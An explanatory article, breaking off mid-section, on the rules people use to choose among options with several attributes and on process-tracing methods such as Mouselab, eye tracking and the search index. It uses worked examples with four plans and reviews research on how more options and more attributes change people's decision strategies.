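# How people simplify choices as options and attributes multiply

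## What does it mean to weigh options in full, and what are the shortcuts?

Multiattribute choice means choosing among options that differ in more than one respect, such as flats that differ in rent and size. A person who must approve one of several plans drawn up by colleagues or an AI system faces such a choice when each plan is strong in some respects and weak in others. That person can weigh every strength against every weakness or take a shortcut, and different shortcuts can lead to different plans.

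Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) recount in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* that early research assumed people search all the relevant information and let each option's good points offset its bad ones. The economist Herbert Simon objected in 1955, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, that there was no evidence people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. Psychologists have since described simpler rules. The same person may weigh everything on one occasion and simplify on the next, and Payne and colleagues list the number of options among the causes of this change.

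An option is one of the things a person can choose. An attribute is a feature, such as cost or safety, that differs between options and that the person uses to judge them. Its weight is a number for how much it matters. A compensatory rule lets strength on one attribute make up for weakness on another. Under a noncompensatory rule, no strength elsewhere can make up for certain weaknesses.

The examples for every rule use the four plans below. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is always better, so a high cost score means a cheap plan.

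| Plan | Safety (weight .4) | Cost (.3) | Speed (.2) | Reversibility (.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| C | 85 | 45 | 85 | 60 |
| D | 45 | 80 | 75 | 95 |

### Rules that add things up

Full weighing, which the literature calls the weighted additive rule, has the person multiply each score by the weight of its attribute, add the products for each option, and take the highest total:

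- A: 36 + 9 + 8 + 4 = 57
- B: 24 + 18 + 11 + 5 = 58
- C: 34 + 13.5 + 17 + 6 = 70.5
- D: 18 + 24 + 15 + 9.5 = 66.5

C wins, although it leads only on speed and comes third on cost. Researchers often use this result as the standard for judging the other rules.

A person who gives safety a weight of .4 and speed a weight of .2 assumes that one point of safety is worth exactly two points of speed, and so that both can be measured on a single scale. Walasek and Brown (2023) deny that any such universal scale exists. They argue that people can compare options only against a more specific value, which may reflect their goals, motivations or current state. If they are right, C's score of 70.5 holds only for one purpose at one time, and a person who cannot settle on weights may lack a common scale rather than patience.

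Someone who ignores the weights and adds the scores follows the equal-weights rule. The totals are 200 for A, 225 for B, 275 for C and 295 for D. D wins because its 95 on reversibility now counts as much as a 95 on safety would. The rule is still compensatory and uses all sixteen scores.

A person can also reach the result of full weighing by comparing two options one attribute at a time. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) described this method in *Intransitivity of Preferences* as an additive difference model, in which the person converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage and adds these up. For C against D, the weighted differences are +16 on safety, −10.5 on cost, +2 on speed and −3.5 on reversibility. They sum to +4, which matches the gap between the options' totals of 70.5 and 66.5. The two procedures always agree when the advantage grows in proportion to the difference,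 but they can disagree when it does not, for instance when a person ignores small differences.

A related but cruder rule is the "majority of confirming dimensions", or majority rule. The person compares two options, counts the attributes on which each is ahead, keeps the winner, and compares it with the next option. B beats A by three attributes to one, and C beats B by the same score. C and D then win two attributes each. In the version that Payne and colleagues programmed, a tie goes to the option that wins on the last attribute compared, here reversibility, so D is chosen. The rule is compensatory in a sense, because several small leads can make up for a large deficit, but the size of a lead doesn't matter.

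### The most important attribute first

The lexicographic rule takes its name from the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. The person chooses the option that is best on the most important attribute and goes to the next attribute only to break a tie. Safety has the largest weight and A has the highest safety score, so the person chooses A without needing to look at its cost score of 30. Under full weighing, however, A has the lowest total of the four options.

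Birnbaum (2010) states the noncompensatory idea as a testable property called priority dominance. If a person decides on an attribute that has priority, no change in the other attributes should reverse the decision. In the example, A would still win by its five points of safety even if C scored 100 on cost, speed and reversibility.

In *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) object to the lexicographic rule mainly when a trivial lead on the first attribute overrides a huge deficit on the second. They see much less wrong with it when options differ by clear steps. For example, if two phone models are at least a hundred dollars apart and one has twice the storage of the other, a buyer who puts price first is not giving up a much better phone to save a few cents.

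The lexicographic semiorder, which Tversky studied, fixes this by adding a just-noticeable difference, a gap below which the person treats two scores as equal. If that gap is 10 points, C's safety score of 85 counts as equal to A's leading score of 90, and B and D are eliminated. C then wins on cost because its score of 45 is more than 10 points above A's 30.

Ignoring small differences on one attribute can make preferences inconsistent, as Tversky showed with three job applicants whom an employer compares in pairs. Suppose the applicants score 2, 3 and 4 on intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 on experience, and the employer decides on intelligence only when the gap exceeds 1, and otherwise on experience. The first applicant beats the second, and the second beats the third, both on experience. But the third beats the first, because their intelligence scores differ by 2. These preferences are circular,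 which violates what economists call transitivity.

Tversky then tried to produce such circles in the laboratory. He built five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed the chance as a divided disc and the prize as a printed figure, so the prizes were easier to compare. In a first session, 8 of 18 Harvard undergraduates tended to choose as he expected, taking the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better odds when they lay at opposite ends of the range. He tested those eight over five weekly sessions, and six made circular choices in the predicted direction. The departure from transitivity was statistically significant for five of the six. None of the students had noticed the circles, and they were almost certain that their preferences were consistent.

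A second experiment had 36 undergraduates choose between college applicants described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The 15 who passed the preliminary screen made circular choices in 30.7 percent of all triples of applicants. The expected rate was 19.9 percent if their underlying preferences were transitive and 30.2 percent if they followed the semiorder.

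Tversky selected participants in advance who were likely to show the pattern, so his figures show that it can be produced reliably in some people. They don't measure how common it is, and he didn't claim they did. Goswami and colleagues add that more recent experiments give no conclusive support for intransitive preference. Circular choices also don't prove that someone took a shortcut. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, the additive difference model yields transitive choices only if each advantage counts in strict proportion to the size of the difference. A person who uses all the information and makes every trade-off, but gives small differences disproportionately little weight, can therefore make circular choices too.

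### Rules with a cutoff

Other shortcuts ask whether a score is good enough. The person sets a cutoff, a minimum acceptable score, and rejects what falls below it.

Satisficing goes back to Simon's 1955 paper, which used the example of a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon's first reply to the objection that any rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 was that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. With several attributes, the person considers the options in the order in which they come, checks each score against its cutoff, and chooses the first option that meets every cutoff. At a cutoff of 50, A passes on safety but fails on cost. B passes on all four attributes, scoring exactly 50 on the last, so the person chooses B without looking at C or D. At a cutoff of 30, A would have passed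 and the person would have chosen it. Order also matters, because at a cutoff of 45, B, C and D are all acceptable and the person chooses whichever comes first.

The conjunctive rule applies the same tests to every option and keeps all that pass. It sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable, so it may leave several or none. With a cutoff of 50, only B passes. Lowering the cutoff to 45 lets B, C and D pass, and raising it to 65 leaves no options.

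Elimination by aspects goes through the attributes one at a time, each time removing the options that fall below a cutoff, until one is left. Payne and colleagues start with the most important attribute. With a cutoff of 50, D fails on safety with a score of 45, then A and C fail on cost with 30 and 45, leaving B as the choice. C is eliminated for falling five points short on cost, although it had the highest weighted total by a clear margin. If D scored 100 on cost, speed and reversibility, full weighing would give it a total of 78 and rank it first, but elimination would still remove it at the first step because of its safety score.

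People also combine rules. Payne and colleagues simulated one combination because researchers had observed people doing something similar in earlier studies. It eliminates options until three or fewer remain, then weighs those in full. Here, elimination on safety removes D, and C wins among the remaining three with 70.5. Full weighing of all the options also picks C, but the combined rule would have missed the improved D.

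### Reading by option and reading by attribute

A person can read the table of plans by option, taking in several scores along one plan's row before turning to another plan, or by attribute, comparing several plans down one column, such as safety, before looking at their costs. Tversky called these "horizontal" and "vertical" processing, and he thought the way options were displayed would influence which one people used. In an election, voters will tend to judge candidate by candidate if each candidate sets out a full programme in turn, and to compare the candidates on each issue if a debate takes the issues one by one.

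He also thought that people find it easier to compare options on one attribute at a time, because both scores are in the same units. Judging how much more intelligent one applicant is than another is easier than combining an applicant's intelligence and emotional stability into one overall score. A buyer comparing two houses may decide that the better style of one cancels the better location of the other, and then only have to decide whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

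The direction of reading is a separate matter from whether a rule is compensatory, as the table shows.

| Rule | Usual reading | Can strength offset weakness? | Winner in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighing | by option | yes | C |
| Equal weights | by option | yes | D |
| Additive difference, proportional | by attribute, in pairs | yes | C |
| Majority | by attribute, in pairs | yes, by count | D, after a tie |
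| Lexicographic | by attribute | no | A |
| Lexicographic semiorder, difference of 10 | by attribute | only after a near-tie | C |
| Elimination by aspects, cutoff of 50 | by attribute | no | B |
| Satisficing, cutoff of 50 | by option | no | B |
| Conjunctive, cutoff of 50 | by option | no | B, the only survivor |

The rules also differ in how much of the table they require. Full weighing needs all sixteen scores and the four weights, whereas ordered elimination at a cutoff of 50 needs only four safety scores and three cost scores. How much accuracy is lost by using fewer scores depends on the kind of choice.

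### Tversky's elimination model

The fixed order in the example is a later simplification. Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, proposed a model in which the order is random. An aspect is something an option either has or lacks. It can be a plain property, such as a colour, or a threshold on a continuous attribute, such as a price below some limit (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015, *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*). At each stage, the person draws one aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and removes every option that lacks it. The draw excludes aspects that all or none of the remaining options have, because they don't distinguish between those options.

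Let S be the set of options still in play. The probability of finally choosing option x from S is

P(x, S) = Σ [w(k) / W(S)] × P(x, S with k)

The sum runs over the aspects k that x has and at least one other option in S lacks. Here w(k) is the weight of aspect k, W(S) is the total weight of all aspects that some but not all options in S have, and "S with k" means the options in S that have k. The formula is recursive, so one calculates the probabilities for smaller sets first. When only one option is left, its probability is 1.

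With a cutoff of 50, B passes every test, so no draw can remove it. A cutoff of 60 illustrates the model better. At that cutoff, A, B and C have the safety aspect, B and D have the cost aspect, and C and D have both the speed and reversibility aspects.

- With probability .4 the person draws safety, and D goes. Cost would now leave only B, while speed or reversibility would leave only C. Their weights are .3 against .2 + .1, so B and C have an even chance.
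- With probability .3 the person draws cost, which leaves B and D. Safety favours B with weight .4, and speed and reversibility favour D with .3 between them. B wins four times in seven.
- With probability .3 the person draws speed or reversibility, and either leaves C and D. Safety favours C with .4 and cost favours D with .3. C wins four times in seven.

In total, B and C each have a probability of about .37 of being chosen, and D has about .26. A is never chosen, because B and C share its only aspect and have others as well. If the person considered the attributes in order of importance, with the same cutoff, they would always choose B. In a passage that Kohli and Jedidi quote, Tversky held that each sequence of aspects corresponds to a state of mind that leads to one definite choice, and that the probabilities reflect how states of mind vary from moment to moment.

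The random draw also solves a puzzle about near-duplicates, which Kohli and Jedidi take from the economist Gerard Debreu. Suppose someone slightly prefers a recording of a Beethoven symphony to one of a Debussy suite, and a shop then adds a second, equally good recording of the same symphony. In a standard logit model, adding an option cannot change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the existing ones, so each recording would be chosen about a third of the time. Under elimination by aspects, the person in effect chooses the composer first, so the Debussy is still chosen nearly half the time and the two Beethoven recordings share the rest. The original Beethoven recording is now less likely to be chosen than the Debussy, though it was more likely before and the person's tastes haven't changed.

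### Why a cutoff is more than an extreme weight

Not every shortcut is equivalent to full weighing with lopsided weights, but the lexicographic rule nearly is. Suppose scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the weights are a billion for safety, a million for cost, a thousand for speed and one for reversibility. A single point of safety then outweighs anything the other attributes can add, so A, the lexicographic choice, also has the highest weighted sum.

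No set of weights makes B the best plan, as long as no weight is negative and at least one is above zero. The averages of C's and D's scores on the four attributes are 65, 62.5, 80 and 77.5, all higher than B's 60, 60, 55 and 50. The average of C's and D's weighted totals must therefore exceed B's total, so at least one of those two plans beats B. Elimination with a cutoff of 50 still chooses B.

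The difference arises before any weighing starts, when the cutoff turns each score into a pass or a fail. Kohli and Jedidi code each aspect as 1 if the option has it and 0 if it doesn't. On that coding A becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, B becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, C becomes 1, 0, 1, 1, and D becomes 0, 1, 1, 1. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 give totals of 8, 15, 11 and 7, so B wins. Ordered elimination is thus a lexicographic rule applied to passes and fails, and a weighted sum can reproduce its choices only after the recoding has discarded the size of every difference. C's 85 on safety now counts the same as B's 60, and its 45 on cost the same as A's 30. A researcher who tried to explain someone's choice of B by fitting weights to the original scores would find none that work.

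## How can researchers tell which rule a person is using?

Researchers can seldom tell from a single choice which rule a person used. Someone who picks plan B from the table of four plans can't have used full weighing, because no weights make B the best. They may have used elimination by aspects, satisficing or the conjunctive rule. Someone who picks C may have used full weighing or a lexicographic semiorder on safety and cost alone.

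A longer series of choices helps only if the rules disagree about enough of them. *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making* (Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner, 2011) gives the example of the priority heuristic, a noncompensatory rule for choosing between gambles. In 89 percent of the tasks in its first published test, the heuristic led to the same choice as cumulative prospect theory, an established model. When other researchers used more tasks on which the two differ, the heuristic did far worse. Jekel and colleagues therefore work out what each candidate rule predicts for every possible task and keep the tasks where the predictions differ most. In simulations of people who followed known rules with some errors, these tasks identified the right rule more often than a random sample of tasks did. However, they may be unlike the tasks people usually face,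 and people may simplify them differently.

In another approach, called policy capturing, researchers fit a regression equation to many of a person's judgments and take a large coefficient as a sign that the person cares about that attribute. In 1983, Billings and Marcus compared this approach with directly observing how people search for information. Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast (2008), in *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation*, cite their study among those suggesting that people often cut down the options with a noncompensatory rule and then weigh the rest, a sequence that one set of coefficients cannot describe. They also describe a study by Larcker and Lessig, in which people judged the stocks of 50 companies and then explained and diagrammed how they had done it. Models built from these explanations predicted 84.4 percent of the judgments, and a linear equation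 predicted 73 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A researcher who had only the equation might have concluded that it described how people made their judgments.

Equations fitted to people's ratings may also not show how they choose, because rating an option is a different task from choosing one. In *The effects of response mode and importance on decision-making strategies*, Billings and Scherer (1988) predicted that, compared with people who choose, people who judge options would look at more information, spread their search more evenly and more often read about one option at a time.

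### Asking people what they did

In process tracing, researchers record what people look at or say before they choose, then use this to infer how they choose. In *Process-tracing methods in decision making*, Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues (2017) consider such data most useful when theories propose different mental processes but predict similar choices.

The oldest method is to have people describe their decisions, either by thinking aloud as they choose (a concurrent protocol) or by reporting afterwards (a retrospective protocol). The researcher then sorts the statements into categories, which takes a lot of time. In 1970, Bettman used this method with five housewives as they shopped, and the computer model he built from their remarks reproduced their purchases with high accuracy.

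Researchers disagree about whether people can report their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little or no access to it. Ericsson and Simon replied that people can give good reports if the researcher asks during the task or immediately after it. Russo, Johnson and Stephens then found that thinking aloud could change how accurately people performed, and that people reporting afterward forgot steps they had taken and described steps they had not. Verbal reports remain attractive because a record of what someone looked at doesn't directly show how they combined the information.

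### Recording what people look at

An information board hides every score in a table, and the person uncovers the ones they want. In Mouselab, the computer version, the person opens a box by clicking on it or moving the mouse over it. The program logs which boxes they open, in what order and for how long. An eye tracker collects the same kind of record by following where the person's eyes rest on a table with nothing hidden.

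Each method can alter the behaviour it records, which Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues call distortion risk. Opening a box takes more effort than glancing, so people may open fewer boxes or avoid going back to them. In a 1977 study by van Raaij, described by Reisen and colleagues, 20 housewives chose among thirteen coffees with four attributes each. They took in more than half of the information when he tracked their eyes, and about a third when they used an information board four months later. They returned to more than half of what they had seen in the eye-tracking session, but never went back to anything on the board. However, they had looked at real packages in the first session, so the recording method was not the only difference.

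Ettlin, Bröder and Henninger (2014), in *A new task format for investigating information search and organization*, note that people search more by attribute when the layout gives each attribute its own row, probably because they are used to reading across a line. They also describe an experiment by Coupey in which 94 percent of the people who had scratch paper used a rule that works option by option, compared with 40 percent of those who were not allowed to take notes. Experiments in which people cannot take notes may therefore make shortcuts look more common than they are when people can.

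### Turning the search into numbers

Researchers usually reduce the record to a few measures. The share of information opened is the number of different boxes a person opens divided by the number available. Variability of search is how unevenly those boxes are spread over the options, for instance the standard deviation of the share opened for each. The search index, which Payne introduced in 1976, describes the direction of reading:

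search index = (option-wise moves − attribute-wise moves) / (option-wise moves + attribute-wise moves)

A move is option-wise if the next box shows another attribute of the same option, and attribute-wise if it shows the same attribute of another option. Diagonal moves, which change both option and attribute, don't count. The index runs from −1 for reading entirely by attribute to +1 for reading entirely by option.

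Suppose someone opens A's safety, A's cost, B's cost, B's safety, C's safety, C's cost, C's speed and finally D's safety. The seven moves are option-wise, attribute-wise, option-wise, attribute-wise, option-wise, option-wise and diagonal. The index is (4 − 2) / (4 + 2), or about +0.33. This person has opened half of the sixteen boxes, three of them for C but only one for D.

*Measures for Quantitative Process-Tracing Methods* (Riedl and Brandstätter, 2006) lists the expected search pattern for each of fourteen rules. With o options and a attributes, a person doing full weighing option by option makes (a − 1) × o option-wise moves and o − 1 moves from one option to the next. For the four plans, that is twelve option-wise moves and three moves between plans. The same reasoning gives the patterns below, if the person starts each plan or pair of plans at safety and uses the cutoff of 50 where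 a rule needs one.

| Rule | Different boxes opened, of 16 | Boxes for A, B, C, D | Search index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighing | 16 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | +1 |
| Additive difference | 16, with B's and C's opened twice | 4, 4, 4, 4 | −0.71 |
| Lexicographic | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| Elimination by aspects | 7 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | −1 |
| Satisficing | 6 | 2, 4, 0, 0 | +1 |
| Conjunctive | 9 | 2, 4, 2, 1 | +1 |

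The direction in which a person reads the information doesn't establish whether their rule is compensatory, though many researchers take a positive index as a sign of a compensatory rule and a negative one as a sign of a noncompensatory rule. Satisficing is noncompensatory but gives a positive index, and the additive difference rule is compensatory but gives a negative one. Small reading habits also change the index. If a person weighs all the information but starts each new plan at the attribute where the last one ended, they make three attribute-wise moves instead of three diagonal ones, and the index drops from +1 to +0.6.

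The other measures help to separate the rules. Under full weighing, people open the same number of boxes for every option and every attribute. Under elimination, they open fewer boxes for each later attribute because fewer options remain. In an example by Riedl and Brandstätter, a person opens four boxes for the first attribute, three for the second and two for the third, and the correlation between an attribute's place in the order and the number of its boxes opened is −.995. The measures cannot be used to distinguish elimination from the lexicographic rule, or the additive difference rule from the majority rule, and Riedl and Brandstätter had not tried them on real data when they published them.

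Ettlin and colleagues checked the index on people they had told which rule to use. Participants picked the fastest of four vehicles on the advice of four friends, each of whom said yes or no to each vehicle. The median index was 0.67 for those who counted every friend equally and −0.84 for those who followed a lexicographic rule. The instructions for the lexicographic rule specified the order of reading, so the −0.84 mostly confirms that people did as they were told. The 0.67 is better evidence for the index, since nobody had told that group how to search.

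### The shape of the table

The index has a flaw that bears directly on the question of how people respond to more options. Böckenholt and Hynan (1994), in *Caveats on a process-tracing measure and a remedy*, worked out how it behaves when people open boxes at random, and concluded that it can mislead. From any box there are a − 1 others in the same option and o − 1 others on the same attribute. A random searcher therefore has an average index of

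(a − o) / (a + o − 2)

If people open boxes at random, the expected index is zero only when the table has as many options as attributes. It is 0 with four options and four attributes, but −0.5 with ten options and four attributes. A researcher who adds six options and sees the index fall by half a point could easily conclude that people had switched to reading by attribute, when they might be opening boxes at random in both tables. The number of moves also matters, because an index based on only one counted move must be +1 or −1.

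Böckenholt and Hynan's remedy, known as the strategy measure, compares the observed difference with the one expected by chance. Under random search it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, whatever the size of the table. If each move is equally likely to land on any box, including the current one, these properties lead to

strategy measure = (D − E) / s

Here D is the number of option-wise moves minus the number of attribute-wise moves, and N is the total number of moves. The expected value of D is E = N(a − o) / (ao), and its standard deviation, s, is the square root of N × [(a + o − 2) / (ao) − ((a − o) / (ao))²].

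A person might make 40 moves through a table with ten options and four attributes. If 3 moves are option-wise and 9 are attribute-wise, the old index is −0.5, but the strategy measure is 0, the value expected from random search. If 2 are option-wise and 20 are attribute-wise, the strategy measure is about −3.6, far outside what random search would normally produce.

The strategy measure has limits too. Its range depends on the size of the table and the number of moves, and Payne and Bettman found weaknesses when the table is square. Riedl and Brandstätter suggest using the old index for square tables and the strategy measure for the rest. The strategy measure also assumes that people can return to a box, so it does not suit displays in which boxes stay open.

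### Two experiments with mobile phones

Reisen and colleagues compared how people searched for information with how they later said they had chosen. In the first experiment, 37 students in Lausanne made 30 choices, each among four real mobile phones shown without brand names. Each student first named the attributes they wanted to see, on average 5.7 of the 33 available, and ranked them. They then clicked on boxes to reveal information about the phones, and the boxes stayed open.

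Afterwards, an experimenter helped each student write their method as steps exact enough for a computer to carry out, including every cutoff and weight. One student's rule kept only phones with both text messages and a vibrating alert, then chose the cheapest and settled ties by size. The students earned one Swiss franc for each choice their rule predicted correctly, but they learned of the interview and the payment only after choosing.

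Of the 31 students with usable descriptions, 30 eliminated phones, 23 added up attribute values, and 22 did both. The rules they described matched 73 percent of their choices, while other students' rules matched 34 percent and guessing would have matched 25 percent. Weighted sums with standard sets of weights matched 55 to 57 percent, and lexicographic rules matched 47 to 51 percent. The described rules had an advantage over these standard rules because they included each student's own cutoffs and weights, while the standard rules used only the ranking of attributes. The students had seen five of their past choices as reminders, but their rules matched their choices overall nearly as well as they matched those five, so the students had not simply made up rules to fit the reminders.

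In the second experiment, 27 students made twelve choices using Mouselab and twelve using an eye tracker, and they could reject all four phones. The search figures below leave out seven students for whom the eye tracker could not be calibrated reliably.

| Measure | Mouselab | Eye tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 36.7 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
| Looks per choice, with repeats | 22.4 | 41.8 |
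| Share of different boxes seen | 59% | 63% |
| Looks that returned to a box | 27% | 57% |
| Students who searched by attribute | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Choices matched by described rules | 69% | 63% |

People looked back far more often with eye tracking, where looking took little effort, than with Mouselab, but they saw nearly the same share of the table and read in much the same direction. The difference in matched choices was not statistically significant. Reisen and colleagues concluded that eye tracking added little for this kind of task and that Mouselab was easier to use.

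Six of each student's choices came up twice, and the students decided the same way both times only 73 percent of the time. A fixed rule can match at most one of two conflicting choices, so no fixed rule could have matched more than about 87 percent of the repeated choices. The students' rules matched 78 percent of the repeated choices that they made consistently.

### From looking to combining

The students' searches did not closely match the rules they described. In two thirds of the trials in the first experiment, they opened at least one more box for a phone that their own rule should already have eliminated. In the second experiment, they looked at about 50 percent more information than their rules required, though they missed only 18 percent of what the rules did require. Reisen and colleagues suggest that people may look around first and settle on a rule, or on its cutoffs, later. Or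 the students may have worked out their rules only when the experimenter asked for them, so a rule that matches most of a person's choices may still not be the one they used.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. Reisen and colleagues cite two studies, one by Rieskamp and Hoffrage and one by Rieskamp and Otto, in which full weighing best predicted people's decisions even though they searched by attribute. These people may keep a running total for every option. For the four plans, the totals are 36, 24, 34 and 18 after safety, and 45, 42, 47.5 and 42 after cost. Adding the other two attributes gives the usual totals. This procedure has a search index of −1, the same as elimination. Riedl and Brandstätter had considered keeping running totals unlikely because it requires so much memory.

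The index is also misleading when a person mixes rules. Someone who checks the safety of all four plans, drops D, and then reads the remaining scores of A, B and C plan by plan makes three attribute-wise and six option-wise moves. The index is +0.33, which suggests option-wise reading and does not show that the person eliminated a plan. Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing the record into stages.

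Mouselab may cause some of the behaviour it records. Glöckner and Betsch reported in 2008 that time pressure pushed people towards noncompensatory rules only when the boxes were closed. With an open table, people's choices were consistent with weighing all the information, even though they took about 1.5 seconds on average. Reisen and colleagues doubt that this explains their own results, because their students searched in much the same way with both methods, had no time limit, and faced more options and attributes.

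Researchers learn more from the boxes a person never opens than from the ones they do, since an opened box may have played no part in the decision. But a person can leave boxes unopened and still be using a compensatory rule. In the experiment by Ettlin and colleagues, people who counted all four friends equally opened an average of only 10.9 of the 16 boxes, because a vehicle can be certain to win or lose before the person has seen every vote. The researcher has to check whether the unseen scores could still have changed the result. For plan D they could, since perfect scores on everything but safety would put it ahead of C. A person who stops looking at D after its safety score has therefore not weighed it in full.

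## Do more options and more attributes change the way people choose?

In most experiments, adding options and adding attributes have different effects on how people choose. Many people switch to a noncompensatory rule when there are more options. When there are more attributes, they ignore some of the information, and researchers disagree about whether they also change their rule. The amount of reading can't fully explain this difference, because both changes can add the same amount. If four plans have four attributes each, doubling either the plans or the attributes raises the number of scores from sixteen to thirty-two.

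Payne (1982), in *Contingent Decision Behavior*, reviewed the early experiments and separated a change in the information people attend to from a change in the rule they use to combine it. If someone choosing among the four plans ignores reversibility but weighs the other three attributes in full, A and B score 53 each, C scores 64.5 and D scores 57. C still wins, but D loses its best score, reversibility, and trails by 7.5 points instead of 4. This person is still using a compensatory rule, because D would win if it scored 100 on both cost and speed. An elimination rule with a cutoff of 50 on safety would reject D even with those scores.

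### More options

Payne concluded that people who choose between two options let strengths make up for weaknesses, while people who choose among several appear to use elimination by aspects or the conjunctive rule. He relied on his own experiments from 1976, those he published with Braunstein in 1978, and Olshavsky's from 1979. As the number of options increased, 17 of 18 people switched rules in this way in the 1976 experiments, but only 14 of 25 did in the 1978 experiments.

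Payne and Braunstein's participants may have changed less often because they were choosing among gambles. A chance of winning means little until one knows the prize, so it makes sense to read each gamble as a whole. Rosen and Rosenkoetter's 1976 study, which Payne also reviews, found more reading by option with gambles, where the attributes depend on one another. The count of 14 also doesn't show what the other eleven people did. They may have weighed everything however many gambles they saw, or simplified even when they saw only two.

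Later research mostly supports the effect of options. Peron's doctoral thesis, *The effects of task demands and cognitive resources on information acquisition* (2007), lists six more studies from the 1980s in which people changed their decision rule as the number of options increased. It also reports how much of the table of information people searched in Payne's 1976 experiments. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

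| Options × attributes | Scores available | Share searched | Scores seen | Scores seen per option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 4 | 8 | 84.5% | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 79.2% | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 47.9% | 30.7 | 3.8 |

Only the first step, from two options to four, isolates the effect of adding options. The share of scores people looked at fell by about five percentage points, although the number they looked at nearly doubled. The large fall came when options and attributes doubled together, so we cannot tell from these three figures which of the two caused it.

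The averages also don't show how people spread their search. With eight options and eight attributes, people saw an average of almost four scores per option. A person could see half the table by reading the same four attributes for every option, or by reading all eight attributes for four options and none for the rest. Peron treats the drop to 47.9 percent as a sign that people used noncompensatory rules more, but the drop alone would also fit a compensatory rule, with people fully weighing half the attributes for every option. The count of 17 people out of 18 is better evidence, because Payne classified the rules people used as well as measuring how much they read.

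Evidence that more options change the order in which people read information is weaker. Payne reports that people in the 1978 experiments searched more by attribute as the number of options increased, but he considered this effect smaller than the change of rule. In both the 1976 and the 1978 experiments, people differed widely in whether they read by option or by attribute. Any shift measured with the search index may also reflect only the shape of the table.

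Timmermans (1993), in *The impact of task complexity on information use in multi‐attribute decision making*, asked 48 participants to choose the most suitable candidate for a job from sets that varied in the number of candidates and the number of attributes describing them. When there were more candidates, participants judged them on fewer attributes, referred to them less on average, and used elimination more.

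In Timmermans's study, people most often judged a candidate's attribute against an absolute standard, as when an employer decides that three years of experience is enough. They made these judgments more often early in a decision than late, as one would expect if they first applied cutoffs and then compared the remaining candidates. Peron cites a 1980 study by Bettman and Park with a similar sequence, where people read mostly by attribute at first and mostly by option later. Both results fit the combined rule that Payne and colleagues simulated.

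Besides eliminating options, people can compare them in pairs. Russo and Rosen (1975), in *An eye fixation analysis of multialternative choice*, recorded people's eye movements while they chose among six used cars. The researchers counted a look from one car to another and back as a comparison of the pair, and checked this interpretation against what people said about their choices. Across three experiments, people chose mainly by comparing cars in pairs, and they picked the pairs largely for convenience.

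A person can also narrow six cars to one by comparing two at a time and dropping the loser. Each rejected car has lost to another car rather than merely missed a cutoff, and the comparison can be compensatory, as it is under the additive difference rule. So having six options doesn't force people to eliminate by attribute.

A change of rule may also have little effect on how accurately a model predicts people's choices. In *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, Johnson and Meyer (1984) had people choose apartments from sets of different sizes, recorded what they said, and fitted a compensatory model to their choices. Johnson and Meyer expected that if people were simplifying, both the attributes they used and the model's weights would change with set size, and both did. They also expected the model to predict less accurately as people moved away from the process it assumed,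 but the results didn't support this. The fitted weights may have shifted enough to approximate the new rule, so checking only the model's accuracy would have missed the change.

### More attributes

In his 1976 experiments, Payne found no evidence that people changed their decision rule when he gave them more attributes. Olshavsky found that people kept the same rule but became more selective about which attributes they used. In his review, Payne concluded that the evidence for a change of rule was strong when people had more options and weaker when they had more attributes.

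One explanation for the difference is that people who eliminate an option can skip its remaining scores, so elimination saves more work the more options there are. When there are many attributes, people can save just as much work by ignoring some of them while weighing the rest as before. For example, if a table has two options and twelve attributes, someone who considers only the four most important attributes reads eight scores instead of twenty-four, without applying any cutoffs.

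Other studies conflict with Payne's and Olshavsky's findings. Peron cites Sundström (1987) and a study of bank loan officers by Biggs, Bedard and colleagues (1985) as evidence that people use noncompensatory rules more as the number of attributes increases. The loan officer study is weak evidence for this, because *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior of Bank Loan Officers* describes the result in terms of "task size", which covers both the number of options and the number of attributes. Peron also cites work by Grether and Wilde (1983) and by Grether, Schwartz and Wilde (1985) in which people ignored the attributes that mattered less to them. That agrees with Olshavsky's result and doesn't require a new rule.

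The disagreement is partly about what counts as noncompensatory. Someone who ignores an attribute in effect gives it a weight of zero, so no score on it can affect their choice. If ignoring attributes counts as noncompensatory, then adding attributes does change the rule people use, but it may not if the test is only whether they trade off the attributes they do use.

People can also merge attributes instead of dropping them. Payne suggested this for gambles with many possible outcomes. A person may set a target, treat all outcomes below it as alike, and add up their probabilities. For example, a gamble might have a .1 chance of losing $50, a .2 chance of losing $20, a .3 chance of winning $10 and a .4 chance of winning $40. If the target is to break even, the gamble becomes a .3 chance of failure and a .7 chance of success. The person still uses every probability but no longer distinguishes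 a loss of $50 from a loss of $20. Payne had found some support for this idea but thought it needed more research.

Peron criticised earlier studies for increasing only the options or only the attributes, because having many more of one than the other can affect how people search. Peron therefore compared tables with equal numbers of options and attributes. In the first of eight studies, 36 students used Mouselab to choose hotels from a table with four options and four attributes and from one with eight of each. Attributes were scored from 1 to 4, and every hotel in a table had the same total score, so the choice depended on which attributes mattered to the student.

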